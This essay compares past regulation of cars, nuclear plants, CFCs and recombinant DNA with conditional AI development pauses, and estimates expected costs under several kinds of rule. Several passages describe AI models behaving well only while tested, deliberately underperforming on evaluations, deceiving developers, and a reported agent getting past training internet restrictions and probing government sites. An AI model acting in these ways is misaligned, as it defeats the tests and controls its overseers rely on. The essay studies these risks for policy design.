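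The rules worked very well over the long run. *Regulating Untaxable Externalities* (Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues, 2022) covers half a century of new American vehicles, whose air pollution per mile fell by more than 99%. Emissions might have fallen anyway as engines improved, so the economists compared California with the rest of the country, and vehicles under stricter limits with those under looser ones. They concluded that the standards caused 50% to 100% of the decline.

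*Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation* (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2007) also found, using patent data, that the standards led companies to invent more emission controls, and that American companies became more innovative relative to foreign ones. Patenting rose in the 1970s and 1990s, when Congress tightened the limits, and fell in the 1980s. Patents are an imperfect measure, since a company can file many without building a cleaner car.

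These gains came with drawbacks beyond higher car prices. Ruckelshaus expected the 1975 equipment to add about $160 to the price of a car compared with 1973. But under the first standards of the 1970s, drivers lost more from worse performance than they paid for the equipment, according to *Nonpecuniary costs of automobile emissions standards* (Bresnahan and Yao, 1985). Jacobsen and colleagues say that strict limits on new cars also encourage people to keep old ones, which now produce most of the pollution.

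Power plants provide some evidence that cars weren't a special case. Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell (2005), in *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation*, found that regulation did more than public research spending to stimulate inventions for removing sulphur dioxide from smoke. Companies also responded to rules they expected but didn't yet face. If AI safety works similarly, a government that bans AI development and funds safety research instead may get less of that research than it hopes.

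### The same companies and the airbag

Carmakers responded less well to a safety rule from the same period. In 1970 the federal road safety agency ordered them to protect front-seat passengers automatically in a crash by July 1973, which in practice meant airbags. General Motors offered airbags from 1974 to 1976, but stopped after selling only 10,000. Airbags returned as standard equipment in the late 1980s, after customers had become more willing to pay for safety.

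Economists David Gerard and Lester Lave attribute the difference to who could grant delays. The EPA could grant only one extra year without an act of Congress, whereas the safety agency could postpone its own rule, so carmakers had more to gain from resisting the safety rule. Lee and colleagues think this explanation neglects the technology, because airbags required carmakers and their suppliers to cooperate closely. If Gerard and Lave are right, a company's incentive to comply depends partly on how hard the deadline is to move. Anthropic could amend its own security standard in the same month it had to meet that standard, so it was even less constrained than the safety agency.

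### Nuclear plants and a condition that builders couldn't meet

In 1976 California barred new nuclear power plants until the state's Energy Commission confirmed that the federal government had approved a proven way to permanently dispose of their most dangerous waste. Like the pause in the Sanders-Casar bill, this ban would end through government action rather than company action.

Under California's ban, a utility could have designed a safer reactor and still not been allowed to build it. Inventing a way to dispose of the waste would not have been enough alone to end the ban, because the method would also have needed federal approval. Utilities challenged the law in court instead, but the Supreme Court upheld it in 1983. Federal law doesn't let states regulate radiation safety, but the Court accepted that California was protecting itself from the cost of plants with nowhere to send their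 waste.

The nuclear industry did pay for work on disposal. Under a 1982 federal law, utilities paid a tenth of a cent for each kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity, and the government promised to start taking their waste by 1998. Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the site in 1987 and overrode the state's formal objection in 2002, but the Obama administration later abandoned the project. Half a century after California passed its law, the United States still has no permanent site for this waste. The utilities paid billions of dollars in fees, but only the federal government could satisfy the California law's condition.

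Since the law passed, no utility has built a new nuclear plant in California, apart from those already under construction at the time. San Diego Gas & Electric abandoned its planned Sundesert plant in 1978 after legislators refused to exempt it. But the law probably explains only a small part of the decline. American utilities almost stopped ordering reactors in the late 1970s, even in states with no such ban, because construction costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had expected. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 added to the decline.

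The case shows that a ban with an exit condition can last as long as a ban without one. It's weaker evidence about the incentive to improve safety, because California accounted for only part of the industry, and utilities elsewhere had their own reasons to want a disposal site.

### Ozone and the market for substitutes

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Companies used CFCs in spray cans, refrigerators and air conditioners. The United States banned them from most spray cans in 1978.

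A company couldn't earn an exemption from the ban on CFC sprays by making its CFCs safer. But it could sell deodorant in a can that used a different gas, while competitors who kept using CFCs could no longer sell theirs. Lee and colleagues credit regulation of CFCs with new propellants and new spray pumps that were cheaper than the ones they replaced. The change was fairly easy, however, because some manufacturers already used other gases and many customers had stopped buying CFC sprays before the ban.

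CFCs were harder to replace in refrigerators. DuPont, their largest producer, studied substitutes in the 1970s but stopped around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely. The substitutes would cost more, and customers had no reason to pay extra. In 1986 the company said it could have them ready in about five years if regulation created a market. The lack of good substitutes that producers cited was therefore partly due to a lack of demand.

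In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve the use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. As evidence of damage to the ozone layer grew and substitutes improved, they tightened the schedule, and industrialised countries stopped almost all production by 1996. The treaty allowed temporary exemptions for essential uses such as asthma inhalers. DuPont and its rivals replaced the old refrigerants they sold with new ones.

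Regulation wasn't the only cause. Scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985 and soon traced it to chlorine from CFCs, which made the danger much harder to dispute. DuPont may also have supported a treaty because it expected to do well in the market for substitutes. One advantage of the ban was that it rewarded companies for replacing a dangerous product, so this motive doesn't count against it.

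Many of the new refrigerants are powerful greenhouse gases, a problem the treaty didn't originally cover. Companies had complied by removing the hazard it named, and in 2016 governments agreed to phase down these gases too. An AI law that banned one kind of system could likewise push companies towards another with different dangers, so a regulator would have to keep monitoring the replacements.

### Recombinant DNA and a halt that researchers could end

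In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists around the world to postpone some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They worried mainly about giving bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and about inserting genes from animal viruses, which might cause cancer. Nobody had been hurt, but they wanted the halt to last until researchers understood the hazards better or had found adequate ways to stop the organisms from spreading.

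Researchers could work on both conditions themselves. In February 1975 about 140 of them met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk. Low-risk experiments would need only ordinary good laboratory practice, while more dangerous ones would need sealed rooms and bacteria that couldn't survive outside the laboratory. They kept the most dangerous experiments off limits.

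Suitable bacteria didn't exist yet. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, spent more than a year disabling a common laboratory strain so that it needed nutrients it wouldn't find in the human gut. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) published binding rules for the researchers it funded in June 1976, 23 months after the letter, and approved the strain later that year. The halt had rewarded safety engineering, because researchers could now use the strain to do the restricted experiments.

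Other features of the case helped the halt succeed. It covered a few kinds of experiment in a small field, so scientists could do other work while they waited. Most of these scientists depended on public grants, which the NIH could withdraw. The biotechnology industry barely existed, and Genentech, one of its first companies, opened in 1976. The feared hazards seem to have been small, and the NIH relaxed its rules substantially within a few years. The halt therefore shows that researchers will build containment when doing so lets them continue their research, but not how well that containment would have worked against a serious danger.

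### What separated the outcomes

| Case | Could the regulated party meet the condition? | Could it offer a substitute? | Could the regulator measure success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supersonic flight | No, however quiet the aircraft | Only slower aircraft | Not in 1973, because nobody knew what level of boom was acceptable |
| Car exhaust | Yes, but later than Congress wanted | Yes, cleaner cars | Yes, in grams per mile |
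| Nuclear plants | No, it needed federal approval | Yes, other kinds of power plant | Partly, because disposal must work for thousands of years |
| CFCs | No, but it could leave the banned product behind | Yes, other propellants and refrigerants | Yes, from production records and the atmosphere |
| Recombinant DNA | Yes, by building containment | Yes, other experiments | Partly, by testing whether the bacteria survived |

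Carmakers and biologists could earn permission by solving the problems their rules set them, and they did. Nuclear utilities couldn't earn permission that way, and the aircraft industry left much of the work to NASA. This fits the Tarn Labs example, in which a reward works only if a company can pass by reducing the danger.

No amount of safety work could win back permission to sell CFCs, but companies developed substitutes because customers still needed refrigeration and spray cans. Substitutes don't always encourage safety work, though. A Californian utility could meet demand by building a gas-fired plant, without doing anything about nuclear waste. A ban on a product is more likely to reward safety work if that work produces something the company can sell.

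The rules governments could choose depended partly on what they could measure. The FAA banned supersonic flight because it couldn't set a noise limit, whereas Congress could set a limit for exhaust and let companies decide how to meet it. Honda and General Motors chose different technologies, and the EPA could judge both with the same test.

Five cases can't isolate the effect of any one of these factors. The industries also differed in profits, technical problems and public support. Even the difference between the airbag and exhaust cases, which involved the same companies in the same decade, has at least two plausible explanations.

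### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The EPA could measure a car's exhaust emissions on a test stand, but nobody has a comparable test for whether an AI system would pursue its own goals if it had the chance. A regulator of frontier developers may therefore be closer to the FAA's position in 1973 than to the EPA's.

Even a good test can mislead regulators if a product behaves differently while being tested. Volkswagen programmed cars to recognise an official emissions test and run more cleanly while it lasted, a fraud that cost the company $22bn in payments, according to Jacobsen and colleagues. Volkswagen's engineers designed this deliberately, but an AI model might learn to behave well during tests without its developer intending it, so even an honest company could submit a model with misleading test results. Regulators can also check cars on the road, but a dangerous AI model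 may do serious harm in ordinary use before they catch it.

A failed test also did little harm in most of these cases. When a General Motors car exceeded the limit, it released some extra pollution and the engineers tried again, so they could learn from hundreds of failures. Developers can learn this way from small failures of AI systems, but not from a failure that lets a system escape human control.

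The court told Ruckelshaus to lean towards the carmakers because wrongly refusing them a delay would do more harm than wrongly granting one. With a very dangerous AI model, wrongly allowing it may do more harm than wrongly holding it back. In that case, a regulator should lean towards holding it back when the evidence is doubtful. Suppose that wrongly holding back a safe model costs $5bn and wrongly allowing a dangerous one costs $1 trillion. A regulator that counted only these costs should hold the model back unless the chance that it was dangerous was below about 0.5%. Few tests of today's models could support an estimate that precise.

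Ruckelshaus's method of checking the companies' claims might also transfer only partly to AI. Like the carmakers, AI developers have a motive to call a proposed standard impossible while legislators are writing it. Once the standard applies, they have a motive to exaggerate how safe their models are. Companies that sell security or testing tools could tell a regulator what is achievable, but they would gain from a strict standard and might promise too much. Ruckelshaus found suppliers most convincing when they warned of problems that could delay their own sales. An AI regulator could look for similar evidence, such as a testing company's admission that its tests can't yet detect a deceptive model.

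## Which rule does best when experts disagree about future capabilities

A regulator can test an existing model it has doubts about, but legislators have to write rules for models that don't exist yet. The experts who advise them disagree about how soon AI will automate its own research and how much would change if it did.

### What the experts expect

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over all coding at a leading developer and then becomes superintelligent, all within 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026) compared the scenario with events up to the end of 2025. It found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted, a figure Lifland and Kokotajlo raised to about 75% in July 2026. They calculated that the same transition would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030 at the 65% pace, allowing for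 slower growth in computing power and staff. In February, Kokotajlo's median forecast for full coding automation was 2029, and Lifland's was the early 2030s.

Some developers expect faster progress. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that existing trends would probably produce "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" if they held for another year or two.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect capabilities to improve quickly and call AI transformative. But they think people and organisations will change more slowly than AI, and that this will determine how quickly AI has its effects. For example, even if AI designs new drugs much faster, patients will still wait years for clinical trials unless someone reforms them. Two of the three compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, which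 the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025.

They take the automation of AI research seriously but think most tests of it measure the wrong thing. AI has improved fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer. When they had frontier agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. But AI may speed up progress even if it can't write good papers on its own, as METR's November estimate for Anthropic suggests.

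The average expert seems to be somewhere in between. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* describes a survey in which experts expect AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030 and to be the "technology of the century" by 2040.

These views lead to different policies. Someone who expects superintelligence by 2030 will want controls on development well before then. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they put more weight on resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They accept that slowing down can provide useful time but object to preserving the status quo as a goal in itself.

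### How past forecasts turned out

Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

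| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90bn by the end of 2026 | $100bn by July 2026 |
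| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers, median: about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: not yet | Not yet |

These misses are less independent than they look, because one wrong guess about the trend makes many forecasts miss in the same direction. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had corrected his mistakes by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were more accurate. If other forecasters have done the same, moving all their current dates forward would be a mistake.

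Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found smaller errors over a shorter period. The median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. Lifland and Kokotajlo report that forecasters predicted 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, but AI reached only 81%. The largest error Epoch AI describes was on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, where forecasters underestimated AI by 20 percentage points. One test doesn't establish a pattern, but hacking is one of the abilities that people writing a safety rule would most need to anticipate.

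The accurate forecasts about the economy fit Kapoor and colleagues' view that society changes more slowly than AI. This is only partly reassuring for safety, because a model can help someone attack a power grid long before it has a visible effect on GDP. Todd's scores are therefore a reason to prepare early, but legislators can't use them to predict when a dangerous model will arrive.

### The expected cost of each rule

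A simple model shows how the choice of rule depends on such forecasts. Let q be the chance that danger arrives. Danger that nobody handles costs 200, in arbitrary units, and a halt costs 10 in lost benefits. Under a conditional rule, developers spend 1 on testing, and the tests trigger a halt in time with probability d if the danger is real. The halt then prevents the harm. A ban costs 10 whether or not there is any danger, and at first it is assumed to work perfectly. The expected costs are:

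- No rule: 200q
- Ban: 10
- Conditional rule: 1 + q × (10d + 200(1 − d))

| Chance of danger (q) | No rule | Ban | Conditional rule, d = 0.95 | Conditional rule, d = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 10 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 20% | 40 | 10 | 4.9 | 10.6 |
| 40% | 80 | 10 | 8.8 | 20.2 |
| 60% | 120 | 10 | 12.7 | 29.8 |

If the trigger works 95% of the time, the conditional rule does better than the ban when q, the level of danger, is below about 46%. If the trigger works only 80% of the time, q has to be below about 19%. In both cases, the conditional rule does better than no rule when q is above roughly 0.6%, while the ban does better than no rule only when q is above 5%.

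Bans can fail because developers may move abroad or work in secret. If a ban fails to prevent the danger one time in ten, its expected loss is 10 + 20q. That is higher than the expected loss under the conditional rule with the 95% trigger at every value of q. With the 80% trigger, the conditional rule has the lower expected loss when q is below about 0.32.

But the halt under a conditional rule could leak in the same ways. If it also fails one time in ten, the limits fall back to about 0.49 and 0.20, close to their values without leaks. Leaks favour the conditional rule only if a halt that follows clear evidence of danger is harder to evade than an earlier one. Shah expected governments to enforce a later halt more firmly because of such evidence. By then, however, they would also have to contain more capable models.

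So far, the chance of danger, q, has been the same under every rule. But a conditional rule could also lower q if the prospect of a halt leads developers to fix problems early. Someone who puts q at 30% and expects the trigger to work 80% of the time would calculate an expected loss of 15.4 under the conditional rule and prefer the ban. If the incentive to do safety work halved q to 15%, the expected loss would fall to 8.2 and the conditional rule would become the better choice.

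A faster fix after the trigger helps far less than better detection, because a missed danger causes a much larger loss than a halt. If developers' efforts to get a halt lifted cut the loss it causes from 10 to 4, the limit for the 80% trigger would rise only from 0.19 to 0.21.

People may also dispute the figure of 200 for the harm from unhandled danger, especially if they fear human extinction. If the harm is 2,000 instead, the conditional rule with the 95% trigger beats a perfect ban only when q is below about 0.08. The trigger would have to work about 99.5% of the time to raise that limit back to 0.46. Two people who agree on the chance of danger and the quality of the tests may still want different rules because one expects a much larger catastrophe.

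### From forecasts to triggers

A sceptic who puts the chance of danger at 0.1% expects a loss of about 1 under the conditional rule and 0.2 under no rule. Accepting the conditional rule therefore adds 0.8 to the sceptic's expected loss, while accepting the ban adds 9.8. Someone who puts the chance of danger at 40% also prefers the conditional rule to the ban if the trigger is good. The AI policy publication Transformer called if-then commitments "worldview-agnostic" for this reason.

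If a test result determines when development stops, people need to agree on which result should stop it, who runs the test, and how often the test misses dangerous abilities, but not on whether AI will automate its own research in 2028. Researchers can study some of this directly, for instance by training dangerous abilities into several models, hiding them, and counting how often testers find them. Success with today's models wouldn't guarantee success with more capable ones, but it would be better evidence than a forecast.

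Experts who disagree about future capabilities can also disagree about which test should trigger a rule. Suppose a rule restricts development once AI can automate AI research. If the test uses tasks with answers a computer can check, Kapoor and colleagues might think it triggers the rule too early. If it requires open-ended research, the AI Futures Project might worry that a company could speed up its progress enormously without triggering the rule. A legislature could use both kinds of test and require stronger evidence of safety after AI passes each one, so it wouldn't have to decide in advance who is right.

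### How triggers fail

In a 2023 debate about conditional pauses, one supporter argued that, if companies followed the rule, an AI system could defeat the trigger only by escaping the developer's control during training or testing, or by deliberately doing badly on the tests. The supporter thought that even a human in the same position probably couldn't do either, and that the chance of an AI doing so before it failed the proposed safety tests seemed negligible.

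The risk of an AI escaping during training now looks less remote. In September 2026 an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got past the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The company paused training, testing and tool-based use of its most capable models. The agent didn't copy itself out of the company, which would have been far more serious, but a rule that applied only at release would not have covered the incident.

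OpenAI had also halted development in July. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to have to pause again. These were in effect conditional pauses, triggered by incidents rather than scheduled tests, and the company itself judged whether the conditions were met. A law could also use such incidents as triggers, but it would then depend on the company noticing them. On the day of the September pause, OpenAI disclosed that it was still reviewing how its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites over the summer (Condon, 2026).

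Ordinary tests can miss an ability even if the model isn't hiding it. The 2023 supporter suggested having at least three auditors examine each model and paying each according to how much ability they could draw out. If each auditor missed a dangerous ability 20% of the time and their mistakes were independent, all three would miss it 0.8% of the time. Auditors who used the same methods would tend to make the same mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller, but paying for results would at least give them a reason to try different methods.

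A dangerous ability can also grow too much between tests. Suppose it doubles every four months and the developer tests for it every six. It can grow almost threefold between tests, so the trigger has to be set at about a third of the dangerous level. If progress speeds up and the ability doubles every two months, it can grow eightfold between tests, and the same trigger would come far too late. Anthropic's 2024 decision to test every six months instead of every three would have been riskier at that pace. A rule could reduce this problem by requiring a test after each set increase in computing power or measured ability, instead of on fixed dates.

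A critic of the 2023 proposal feared a more sudden jump. Human brains aren't much larger than chimpanzee brains, yet humans can do far more, so a modest increase in an AI system's computing power might take it from a useful assistant to something better than any expert. On this view, there may be little warning between a safe model and one that could spread across the internet in millions of copies. People who expect gradual progress reply that evolution selected humans for useful skills in a way it didn't select chimpanzees, so brain size alone explains less of the gap. The critic found this only slightly convincing. Someone who agrees with the critic should use a low value of d in the model above, no matter how good the tests are.

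The critic also pointed out that a halt might come too late even if the test worked, because other developers could find better algorithms and reach the same level of danger with less computing power. The supporter answered that regulators should keep testing the strongest models during the halt, tighten the limits if necessary, and withdraw released models that outsiders had made more dangerous. The supporter accepted that this plan would rule out releasing model weights, since nobody can withdraw a model whose weights are available to download. Better algorithms would undermine an unconditional pause in the same way.

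### Thresholds that move

Even a sound trigger can fail if people reinterpret it after a model reaches it. As a remedy, some advocates of a halt have proposed retroactive if-then commitments, in which companies ask what they would have promised several years ago and act as if they had promised it. In 2020, for instance, a cautious person might have written that developers should pause if an AI system behaved deceptively or pretended to share its developers' goals. Models have since done this, or something close to it. Under the proposal, companies would therefore have to pause at least until safety researchers agreed on the right protections and the companies put them in place.

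The proposal is a useful check on the excuses that Mowshowitz expects from people rushing to release a model. Its advocates argue that these excuses shouldn't matter much, because a developer should stop when a system looks potentially dangerous, without waiting for proof.

However, people also learn things that justify changing a threshold. Models turned out to be capable of some deception while still too weak to do much with it. Someone in 2020 might have assumed that any AI able to deceive people could also escape from them, and a pause at the first sign of deception might have come years earlier than necessary. It is also hard to know what a company would have promised in 2020, so each side can imagine a promise that supports its own view.

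Writing down the reason for each threshold would help. If a law stopped development at a certain hacking score because models with that score could shut down a water system, a developer asking for a change would have to show that they couldn't. The retroactive proposal's exit condition gives a developer less to work towards, because it depends on a consensus that no company can produce alone.

### Setting the trigger early

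Supporters of conditional rules answer many of these objections by proposing a safety margin. If a test may be late or inaccurate, the rule can take effect while models are still well below the dangerous level. The critic in the 2023 debate replied that a wide enough margin might already have required a pause then.

An earlier trigger catches more real danger but also halts more harmless development. Suppose moving the trigger earlier raises d from 0.8 to 0.95 but also halts development in 30% of harmless cases.

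| Chance of danger (q) | No rule | Ban | Late trigger | Early trigger | Early trigger with a quick exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 10 | 1.5 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 20% | 40 | 10 | 10.6 | 7.3 | 5.6 |

Someone who puts the danger at 20% prefers the early trigger to both the late one and the ban. The person who puts it at 1% would now rather have no rule, so the early trigger loses some of the support that made the conditional rule attractive. In the last column, developers can quickly show that a harmless model is harmless, which reduces the harm of a false alarm from 10 to 3. The person at 1% then finds the early trigger almost as good as no rule. A clear exit condition therefore rewards safety work and also makes a cautious trigger acceptable to people who think the caution is unnecessary.

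Governments also need to pass the law before any model reaches the threshold. Transformer warned in 2024 that legislators might be too late if they waited for a model to cross a threshold and then took another 24 months to act. It recommended setting up the framework early but called it premature to write particular thresholds into law. Amodei reasoned similarly for Anthropic, supporting only transparency rules in 2023 and 2024 because he feared that detailed laws would miss the most important risks. By June 2026 he wanted compulsory outside tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. He would reserve harsher measures in case AI became more like nuclear material than aircraft.

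This approach avoids some badly designed rules, but it uses up time. Amodei himself worried in June that governments' early actions were at least a year behind the technology. His proposal that month would have let the government block a model's deployment. After the incidents during OpenAI's training, his November plan extended that power to training and internal use. Congress may need several years to make a similar correction, so a law that let an agency add triggers and move them earlier would be safer than one with a fixed list.

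### Preparing for a missed warning

Resilience can reduce the damage when a trigger fails. A country might fix software vulnerabilities faster, keep manual controls in its waterworks, or stockpile protective equipment against a new disease. If such measures halved the harm from unhandled danger from 200 to 100, the conditional rule with the 80% trigger would beat the ban up to a q of about 0.32, instead of 0.19. Having no rule would also be less harmful, so a ban would be better than no rule only if q were above 0.10.

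People don't need to agree about superintelligence to want these measures, because most of them also help against human hackers and natural diseases. They also protect against foreign and downloaded models, which an American trigger can't cover. This is an important advantage if Kapoor and colleagues are right that capable models will remain widely available.

Resilience gives a developer no new reason to fix its models, though. It would also help much less against an AI system that could take control from the people responsible for recovery. Kapoor and colleagues present it as one of a broad set of defences that still includes alignment.

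### Testing on a few users first

Developers and regulators can disagree about a finished model as well as about future ones. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) asked how a regulator should deal with a developer who is more optimistic about the risks than the regulator is. In their model, a single developer has built an AI system and can sell it over two periods. Harm to the public grows with the number of users, and neither side can change the other's beliefs.

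Economists often recommend taxing a company for the harm it causes. Suppose each user would pay $100 for the system. The regulator expects each extra user to cause $150 of harm to other people, but the developer expects only $50. If the regulator taxes the harm after it happens, the developer expects to pay $50 per user and releases the system, even though the regulator expects the release to do more harm than good. The tax would have worked if the regulator and developer had agreed about the risk and the developer could pay for all the damage.

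The regulator could instead charge the $150 in advance, which would stop the release. But it might also want a small trial to find out who is right. An optimistic developer expects the trial to succeed and lead to a profitable release, so it is willing to pay to include too many people. To correct for this, the regulator would need to know how optimistic the developer is. Asking wouldn't work, because the developer would exaggerate its worry to pay less tax.

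Guerreiro and colleagues found that a regulator can solve the problem with direct limits, applied in two stages. If the expected harm is low enough, the regulator allows full release immediately. Otherwise it caps the number of users in a trial, then uses the results either to approve full release or to order the developer to withdraw the system. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes, because any developer at least as optimistic as the regulator wants a trial at least as large as the cap and so will include as many users as the cap allows.

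The best size for the trial is

K × (a × B / C)^(1 / (1 − a))

up to a maximum of K, the number of users that guarantees an informative result. B is what that result is expected to be worth, and C is the expected net harm of a trial with K users. The number a is between 0 and 1, and is lower when a few users reveal a lot. If K is 10,000, a is 0.5, and B equals C, the best trial has 2,500 users and a 50% chance of an informative result. A developer that thought B was 1.6 times C would want 6,400.

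The two-stage rule does better than only banning the riskiest systems, because under such a ban developers would still release moderately risky ones too widely. Financial regulators already use a similar method. In 2015, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority began letting firms test new products on limited groups of customers, and more than 50 regulators have followed. But the paper doesn't measure the incentive to fix safety problems, because the developer in its model chooses only the price and the number of users. A real developer could use the first stage to find and fix a flaw before the final decision.

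The result assumes that the regulator can reverse the trial completely and that a small trial does little harm. Under these assumptions, the best trial always includes at least a few users. Both assumptions fail for the most dangerous AI systems. A system that can escape its developer's control might do so with one user, or during training before it has any. If a trial's results are worth 5 in the units used earlier and an escape would do 200 units of harm, the trial is worth running only if the chance of escape is below 2.5%. Developers and regulators who disagree about the danger will probably disagree about that chance too, and they can't safely settle that disagreement by running the trial.

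A regulator could require safer tests first, with the system cut off from anything it could damage. OpenAI announced in October that it would no longer let frontier models use the internet during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). This limits what a misbehaving agent can reach, but a model that behaves well offline may behave differently once it is connected.
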